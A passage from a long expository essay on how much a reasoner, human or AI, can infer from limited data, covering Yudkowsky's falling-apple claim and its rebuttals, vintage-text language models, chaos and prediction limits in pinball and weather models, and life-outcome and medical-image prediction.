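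The humans stand for an AI system that is smarter and faster than its makers, and for most of the story they have one slow sensor and no actuator. The story is fiction, so their inferences succeed because Yudkowsky decided they would. But he also claims that in the real world, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity might not be the leading theory, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

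### The most that one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. The bit will be 1 with probability p, and will then eliminate the other hypotheses, whose probability is 1 − p. It will be 0 with probability 1 − p, and will then eliminate p. On average it eliminates

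$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two sides are equal only when p is one half. A very surprising bit can eliminate far more than half of the probability. For example, if p is 1% and the bit is 1, it eliminates 99%. But this happens only one time in a hundred, and a bit with p at 1% eliminates only about 2% on average.

Each perfect bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely hypotheses, so thirty bits can reduce a billion hypotheses to one (2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824). At the same rate, 4,194,304 perfect bits could pick out one hypothesis from a set whose size is a number with over 1.26 million digits. A limit of 4,194,304 bits is therefore no reason to expect that a slow channel will keep a system ignorant.

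The count assumes that each bit is reliable and splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. If one bit in ten is wrong at random, as with the coin sensor, each carries only 0.531 bits of information, so it takes at least 57 of them to convey as much as 30 reliable bits. A bit eliminates nothing if every remaining hypothesis predicts it equally well. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version.

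### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky describes a perfect reasoner using Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations. Before any data arrives, a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. Legg and Hutter built the same preference for simplicity into their measure of intelligence. The reasoner then discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

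Suppose the data so far is 010101. A ten-digit program that alternates forever fits this data, and so does a fifteen-digit program that alternates for six steps and then prints only 1s. The first program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight because it is five digits shorter. If no other programs were left, the reasoner would give the next bit a 32 in 33 chance of being 0. A 1 would rule out the shorter program.

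This means that a theory needs one more bit of evidence for each extra binary digit it takes to write down. A theory 20 digits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable, so it needs 20 bits of evidence in its favour to become equally probable.

No computer can carry out the method, because it involves running every possible program, including those that never finish, and no general test can identify those in advance. It is useful as an upper limit on inference, and Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near it. That is probably true, but we can't infer from it how near any machine could come or what three frames of an apple contain.

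### What three frames of an apple leave open

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal answered the claim about the apple in detail. He grants that the first images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, some marks disappear at one side, and new ones appear at the other. A system could guess from this that it is looking at a solid, three-dimensional object.

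It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple drops 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which a webcam could easily register. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so it takes at least a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. Further frames soon stop helping. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could reveal that the first 2,000 did not. He also points out that an expensive camera is no better than a toy one if its lens cap is on.

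The footage shows that things accelerate downwards, but it doesn't show that masses attract each other. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. (Einstein started from a very similar idea, that nobody in a closed box can tell gravity from acceleration.) To prefer Newton's explanation, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, and Occam's razor counts against that assumption.

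Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they go straight down and don't approach each other. They do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

$$F = \frac{G m^2}{d^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². After ten seconds in empty space, each apple would have moved about 1.3 nanometres, or roughly a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre. (titotal gives an acceleration ten times smaller, but this error does not affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull between the apples.

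More footage would not necessarily help. Two apples close together change how the breeze flows around them, which could push them slightly towards each other in every video. Averaging would not remove this error, because it isn't random. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed conditions that don't occur by accident, including balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

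The blade of grass has the same problem. A system could model it as a thin sheet that bends under its own weight. But its shape depends on its mass, density and stiffness, and the stiffness depends on plant cells too small for a webcam to resolve. Many combinations of these unknowns give the same curve.

titotal illustrates his post with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have correctly deduced from them that either theory governed what they showed. A system that receives only pictures has to take this possibility seriously too.

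### The price of getting from laws to pixels

Some commenters on the post defended Yudkowsky. One guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write as a program, while a few images supply megabytes of data. On those figures, the data looks more than sufficient.

Another commenter replied that the laws take up only a small part of the program. A program that prints what the webcam records must also specify that there is a camera, that it stands on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. These linking rules take far more digits than the laws, and Solomonoff induction gives every digit the same penalty. It might therefore favour stranger laws that need shorter linking rules. For example, "red patches speed up towards the bottom of the picture" is a poor law of nature, but it needs little linking to the pixels. The first commenter thought that a megabyte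 of linking rules might be enough, and that a gigabyte of video might supply enough data. Nobody in the discussion had a calculation to settle the question.

Counting megabytes of image data also overstates how much evidence the images provide, because nearly all of the data is unpredictable detail, as in the images that Finzi and colleagues tested. The random specks in a frame are noise under every theory of gravity, so they don't help distinguish one theory from another.

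A better objection is that Newton's theory may not be simpler than Einstein's. titotal treats Newton's theory as the default, which general relativity could displace only with evidence such as the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post has 38), which is about a hundredth of a degree. One commenter asked why Newton's theory should be the default. The two theories agree for falling apples, and to someone fluent in curved geometry, Einstein's equations may be no more complicated than Newton's. He added that it is hard to write code that solves Einstein's equations, but this is separate from how long the equations are.

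titotal's answer was that general relativity does look natural to someone who already has special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, and the electromagnetism behind it. A system with three frames of an apple has neither. The commenter, for his part, declined to defend the claim about three frames, and said his point was only that general relativity might be comparably simple.

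### Listing a theory and having reason to believe it

Much of this dispute comes from two readings of Yudkowsky's claim. titotal takes it to mean the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory would be under consideration, which could mean a much lower probability.

A reasoner can consider a theory before it has any evidence for it. A Solomonoff reasoner gives some weight to every theory that a program can express, so it is already considering general relativity before the first frame arrives. Mathematicians can do something similar. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein used them. Coming up with a theory takes computation and imagination, which sensors don't directly limit.

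Belief works differently. For two theories A and B and data D, probability theory gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side compares the probabilities of the two theories after seeing the data, and the first fraction on the right compares them before. The last fraction compares how probable each theory made the data. At webcam precision, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same frames of a falling apple, so this fraction is 1 and the data don't change the comparison. If the superintelligence favoured general relativity after the third frame, it must have favoured it beforehand, on grounds of simplicity. The footage may rule out theories in which apples hover, but by the data processing inequality, further analysis of it would not help distinguish these two.

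So the claim is defensible if it is only about listing possible theories, but it fails if it is about having reason to believe one of them. Anyone who wants to use a theory, for instance to correct satellite clocks, needs to know which one on the list is true.

titotal adds that no real AI system would be anywhere near this constrained. A language model has read about Mercury's orbit, Cavendish's balance and a great many other experiments. For such a system the useful question is how much more it could infer from the observations that people have already made.

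### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text written before 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) dates his remarks on such an "Einstein Test" to 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit. If a model passed, it would show that the observations available by 1911 were enough to find the theory, and that other physicists had lacked the reasoning to do so.

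An ordinary model cannot take the test because it has read the answer. Telling it to behave as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably work either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore train new models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by how many bits each needs to encode a byte of text from before and after its cutoff:

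| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Extra bits per byte on later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 30% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (a modern model) | 2023 | 8 billion | 42% |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count roughly indicates its size. All the models, including the modern one, have trouble predicting later text. But these figures reflect new names, events and habits of speech as well as new ideas, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could make a discovery.

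Michael Hla's GPT-1900 suits the test in one respect, because its training text ends before both special and general relativity. But it is very small by current standards. Talkie is larger, but its training text runs to the end of 1930, fifteen years after general relativity, so it can only be tested on later discoveries.

The most detailed published account is *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes training talkie on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. It quotes Hassabis's question but reports no attempt to answer it. Instead, the researchers tested whether models trained on such text, which predates digital computers, could learn to program. They showed the models a few short Python programs, set them new problems and allowed a hundred attempts at each.

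The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It did this by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The edit is tiny, but Talkie had no programming in its training data to copy from, and Levine and colleagues think the edit suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

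Their report also shows how hard it is to keep later influences out of the experiment. Some later text got through the filters, so Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which introduces modern habits. If a model like this produced a discovery made after its cutoff date, someone would have to check that the idea was not in its training data.

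Failure would be hard to interpret too. Levine and colleagues found that training on old text transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model trained on garbled scans may fail because the scans are bad, because the model is too small, or because the answer isn't in the text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than the systems that now prove famous theorems, so we could not infer from a poor result what a stronger reasoner could have found in the same library.

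### Whether a language model can make the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model would fail Hassabis's test however well it had read the physics of the day. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a letter in which Einstein sketched how discovery works. In Einstein's account, people begin with experience, jump by intuition to a set of axioms, and then deduce consequences that they can check against experience.

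Zahavy matches this sketch to three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy says that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither kind of inference could have produced general relativity.

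Too few observations conflicted with Newton's theory for induction to lead to a new one. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to the pull of gravity on it, as the theory assumes. Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to learn from.

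Deduction could not do it either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. It might even have saved Einstein some time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields. The observations they needed were already available, but this faulty reasoning delayed the theory by two years.

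According to Zahavy, Einstein's axioms came from imagined bodily experience. Einstein pictured a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through space, who would feel as if he were standing on Earth. A language model has never felt itself fall, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of this step. He suggests that models might manage it if they could act in simulated worlds, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* notes that he thinks language models are capable of some kinds of abduction. They can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, but he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

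Yudkowsky and Zahavy both start from the fact that Einstein needed very little new data. Yudkowsky concludes that a better reasoner would need even less, while Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have relied on something other than reasoning over data. But Zahavy's own account of the history includes another possible explanation, a contradiction between existing theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. This contradiction was visible on paper by 1905. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could spot it, and doubts only that the system could find the right way to resolve it.

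### Routes that need no elevator

At least one other argument leads to the repair. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points to a later derivation by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman's derivation starts from special relativity and quantum field theory, and assumes that a massless particle of "spin 2" carries gravity. Spin describes how something changes when it is rotated, and a spin-2 pattern looks the same after half a turn.

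Such a field must respond to energy. Because the field itself carries energy, it must also respond to itself, which complicates the equations. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) explains that requiring all this to be consistent leads to exactly Einstein's equations. *Reimagining Gravity* (2026) adds that physicists can derive the equivalence of gravity and acceleration this way "instead of imagining space elevators and falling apples".

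This derivation is a good answer to the claim that the theory requires a felt experience of falling, but a weaker one to Hassabis's challenge, because quantum field theory did not exist in 1911 and the people who worked out the derivation already knew what result it should reach. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* also warns that the derivation does not by itself capture how gravity shapes space, time and causality.

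Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a second counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, and he did not get there by imagining a bodily sensation. They say he was driven by a contradiction in classical theory, which predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. But Planck was also trying to explain new infrared measurements made in Berlin that year. His case supports the view that a body was unnecessary, but it is a poor example of discovery without new instruments.

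Balani and Panda do not conclude that language models can make the jump, because in their view the models lack any mechanism that penalizes a wrong belief enough to make the model abandon it. They cite tests in which a model's uncertainty about its own output barely rose while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This is a weakness in judging its own answers, but it may have nothing to do with inventing theories. Balani and Panda acknowledge this possibility, and have not tested whether adding such a penalty would improve a model's hypotheses.

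Farmer (2026) gives a narrower reply in *Abduction Without a Body?*, arguing that a good diagram can sometimes substitute for a body. In his example, a model received a figure from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. Farmer treats this as a reason to investigate further, since one case cannot show how often models can do this. He accepts that people with bodies created the diagrams, but denies that a body is needed to use them.

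*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump from observations to theory into four steps and tests the first two, which are roughly dropping a familiar answer when the stated constraints exclude it and finding one that fits. Several of the fourteen models could do this across 259 problems. However, the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) identifies much the same gap. It sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and its list of examples by AI has a question mark for new frameworks.

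## Prediction tasks in which the data set the limit

A failed prediction supports the ceiling argument only if the data lacked the answer, not if the reasoning was poor. For some systems, physicists can calculate how far ahead anyone can predict from a given measurement. For others, researchers have to experiment, for example by improving the data while keeping the predictor fixed, or by giving the same data to many predictors.

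### How chaos uses up a measurement

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Let e₀ be the error in a measurement of the starting state, and eₙ the error in the prediction n steps later. While the errors are small, on average

$$e_n \approx 2^{\lambda n} e_0$$

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which has its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. In this form its unit is bits per step, and λ = 1 means that errors double at every step. If a prediction is useful as long as its error stays below some tolerance E, it lasts for

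$$n \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

steps. With λ = 1, halving the measurement error buys one more step. A sensor with an error of a thousandth of the tolerance gives about ten useful steps. Twenty steps take a sensor a thousand times better than that, and thirty take one a million times better. Computing speed does not appear in the formula.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) shows that a deterministic system can preserve or destroy information but never create it, so its present state fixes everything that will happen. But in a chaotic system, the distant future depends on details of the present state too small for any sensor to measure.

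### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could see the future as plainly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited computing power would have to start from imperfect measurements, and that chaos would then make some predictions impossible. They infer that some skills have a low ceiling, because planning often depends on prediction.

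In a companion post, *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) considers three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

Two possible paths of the ball run parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disk of radius R at points where its edge faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap of L = 5 cm, they are at least 2L/R × d = 5d apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about 2.3 bits per bounce.

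If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would allow prediction of about six bounces, and one ten thousand times more accurate would add only about six more. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits further improvement, because measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain.

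The calculation is sound, but it is much less clear what it implies about skill. Heninger writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet he also writes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

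*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that published both posts, is more careful. It compares tic-tac-toe, which almost everyone can play perfectly, with chess, which machines play far better than people, and pinball, where nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. It acknowledges that a machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the chaotic parts of the table.

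*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also rule out human planning, yet people manage to plan while living among chaotic systems. On this view, the important question is how much predictable structure people have not yet found, which chaos theory does not quantify.

Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator could not predict their exact responses. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that ordinary people manipulate each other all the time without anything like an exact forecast.

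### Steering needs the same bits, spread over time

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also makes it easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Touchette and Lloyd, who proved a limit on how much uncertainty a controller can remove, also calculated how much sensor data is needed to steer a chaotic system.

Suppose a controller must keep a system within a range of width ε, and the system stays chaotic whatever the controller does. Without a reading, the range of possible states grows in one step to at least 2^λ × ε, where λ is the smallest exponent that the controller's actions allow. A reading of log₂ n bits shows which of n equal parts of the range the system is in. The controller can then choose an action for that part, which is ε/n wide and grows to at least 2^λ × ε/n. This fits within the original range only if n is at least 2^λ, so the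 controller needs at least λ bits per step.

For the pinball this comes to about 2.3 bits per bounce. Predicting 100 bounces would take a single measurement with about 232 bits of precision, far more than physics allows. Steering the ball through 100 bounces takes about as many bits in total, but the controller can collect them 2.3 at a time. An ordinary camera would suffice if it were fast enough and something could nudge the ball between bounces. One commenter on the pinball post cites fusion reactors, where fast but not very clever control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place.

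So a limit on prediction does not necessarily limit control. But this kind of control requires a data channel that stays open. If the controller loses contact, the remaining error starts to grow again, and within a few steps the system is no longer in its target state.

### Weather forecasts corrected after the event

Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have held that day-by-day forecasts cannot be useful much beyond two weeks, because small errors grow quickly and spread to larger scales. The two-week estimate comes from a 1966 study that found errors doubled every five days in an early atmospheric model.

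Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit by improving the starting data without changing the predictor. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on a reanalysis for 1979 to 2015. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and ran the forecast again. They first fitted the forecast to two days of weather, then lengthened the period in three-day steps, up to 14 days.

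The procedure reduced the squared error at ten days in every case, by 86% on average and 77% in the worst case. With the fitting extended to 32 days, forecasts from 61 of the starting times stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days. The adjustments were no larger than the typical error in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

The same model could apparently forecast almost a month ahead from a better starting point, which suggests that the data were the limit. But the adjustments to the starting point used the later weather that the model was meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim accept that nobody knows how to find such starting conditions in real time, and they present the result as proof that the conditions exist. Another problem is that the adjusted values might work because they cancel out GraphCast's own errors, rather than because they describe the atmosphere better.

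A more accurate description of the starting conditions should help any good model, but the adjusted conditions helped a second network, Pangu-Weather, much less than they helped GraphCast. At four days the error fell by 62% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Part of the gap has causes unrelated to the accuracy of the adjusted conditions. For instance, GraphCast starts from conditions at two times six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. Still, much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

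A follow-up makes the original result even harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also did the reverse, keeping the starting conditions fixed and tuning the model to the later weather. Across 36 starting times in 2017, tuning only the model cut the error over ten days by 76%, tuning only the starting conditions cut it by 79%, and tuning both cut it by 80%. Someone who saw only one of the first two figures would blame the error on whichever had been tuned, the model or the starting data.

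Correcting the model separately for each day of the forecast cut the error by 87%. Vonich and Hakim warn that a procedure with this much freedom may just fit the peculiarities of one stretch of weather. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predictability.

They also tried using Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure kept a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the procedure adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers instead. The resulting starting conditions, used alone, reduced forecast error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Without the check, the reductions were 79% and 14%. The 31% and 21% figures are a more believable estimate of how much forecasts would gain from better data, although the two models may share some errors because they learned from the same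 reanalysis.

### When more detail makes the forecast worse

These models may also be a poor guide to the atmosphere's limits because they lack the "butterfly effect". In physics-based models, tiny errors grow very fast at first, which causes the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may hardly matter for large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions.

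They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw everything at short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks that saw only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its version with 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps shows butterfly-like error growth and lasts 2.0 days. (The one-hour version also has to take 24 times as many steps, which gives it more chances to go wrong.)

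Extra variables could never make an ideal reasoner's predictions worse, because it could ignore them. They did make the networks' predictions worse, so the problem is how the networks learn, not what the data contains.

Discarding detail also helps at longer range. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather. Its forecasts were about as good overall as those of the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This is consistent with the two-week limit, which applies to the weather on a particular day. Someone can know that a month will probably be wet without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th.

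*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addresses a different shortage. Weather records cover only a few decades, so they contain few examples of slow climate processes. The researchers used an existing AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather and trained a second model on it. After some adaptation to real conditions, the second model's skill was comparable to that of the European system, and it improved as the amount of artificial data grew. AI weather models learn from historical records, so at least part of the gain probably came from information already in those records.

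### Six outcomes at age fifteen

No one has equations for a teenager's school grades, so no one can calculate a prediction horizon for them as Heninger did for the pinball. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) instead asked many teams to predict life outcomes from the same data. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families from a child's birth to age 15 and interviewed them six times.

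Each team received nearly 13,000 variables per family, covering the years up to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. It then had to predict up to six outcomes for the other half. These included the child's grade point average, a measure of perseverance called grit, and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The 160 teams used methods ranging from ordinary statistics to complex machine learning.

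The Challenge scored predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that even the best models reached only about 0.2, and only for some of the outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average every time. Salganik and colleagues report that the best models were only slightly better than a simple four-variable benchmark. The error depended strongly on which family's outcomes a model was predicting and only weakly on the technique.

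All the techniques may have failed on the same families because they had too few examples to learn from. The teams had data on about 2,100 families, with six times as many variables. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests another possibility, that too much changes in the six years between the last data and the outcome. The review therefore goes too far in taking the shared failures as a sign that some people are intrinsically hard to predict, whatever the algorithm.

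Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed them in depth. They organised what they found with a standard formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^\star)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^\star-\hat f)^2\big]$$

Y is the outcome, f̂ is the model's prediction, and f* is the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded variables, which is the true average outcome among all families with the same values of those variables. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect reasoner with these data. The second is the learning error, which arises because the model had too few examples or used them badly.

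Lundberg gave Nautilus the example of a parent who dies during the child's teenage years. Nothing recorded by age nine would reveal this, so no computation can help. Learning error, by contrast, shrinks as the number of families grows. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large data sets. Their interviews make it plausible that irreducible error and learning error both contributed, but 40 interviews can't show how much of the unexplained 80% each accounts for. How much error is irreducible also depends on which variables were collected, because a question about the parents' health might have made that death easier to predict.

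A later study, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024), had far more examples, drawn from Danish registers that cover about six million people. The researchers treated each life as a sequence of events, such as jobs and diagnoses, and used these sequences to train a network of the type behind language models. The network was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Death is a very different outcome from school grades, though, so this doesn't show how the Challenge would have turned out with a thousand times as many families.

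### What doctors had not seen in their own images

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and assume that data contain nothing more than they can see in them. Eye doctors look at photographs of the retina every day but had no way to tell a patient's sex from them. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of 284,335 patients' retinas, taken with ordinary cameras. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Its estimates of patients' ages were off by about three and a quarter years on average.

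Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Their networks identified patients' self-reported race, scoring between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists cannot do this. Body mass index and differences in disease did not explain the result, and the networks could still identify race when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could hardly tell they were X-rays.

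In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) later showed that the networks' predictions depend partly on how staff take and process the images, which differs somewhat between groups of patients. An X-ray file therefore contains information about the chest and, unintentionally, about the hospital's procedures.

### Knowing a data limit in advance

Estimates of how much data a task requires can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a past state almost identical to today's and checks what followed. Neural networks learn general rules for how the weather changes, and can apply what happened in one region to another. The old estimate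 applied only to the search method, and the people who made it could not have known how much better another method might do.

Heninger could state his limit in advance because he knew the exact rules of motion, the best precision that physics allows, and that nothing would touch the ball after launch. People rarely know all three. They know none of them when predicting a teenager's grades. In weather forecasting, they know the equations well but disagree about how strongly small errors affect large-scale weather.

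Without such knowledge, researchers can train models on more and more examples and watch the error. If it keeps falling, the earlier models had not extracted everything in the data. If it levels off at the same point for many different methods, missing information is more likely the cause, and adding a new variable is a good way to check. But a plateau does not prove that information is missing, because the networks trained on rule 30 never improved even though their input contained everything they needed.

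## What text can and cannot convey about the physical world

Most of what a language model has learned about the physical world came from people's written observations, which have gaps because nobody writes down everything they notice. How much these gaps matter depends on whether a model can infer the missing information from what people did write down.

### What a description leaves out

The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares language to a codebook shared by speaker and listener. The word is only an index into the codebook, and the listener supplies the picture from memory. The word therefore conveys the general shape of a car but not the dent in a particular car's door.

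Describing something can even damage the memory of it. In one experiment, people watched a video, and some then described the face of a person in it. When 22 laboratories repeated the experiment with a 20-minute wait between the video and the description, people who had described the face were 16 percentage points less likely to pick it out of a lineup than those who hadn't. When people described the face straight after the video, the drop was only 4 points across 31 laboratories.

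The loss also depends on the sense and the language. Across 20 languages, smell was usually the hardest sense to put into words. English speakers mostly name the source, as in "it smells of lemon". Speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name them as consistently as they name colours. So a model trained on English text gets a poor record of smell partly because of how English describes smells.

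### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

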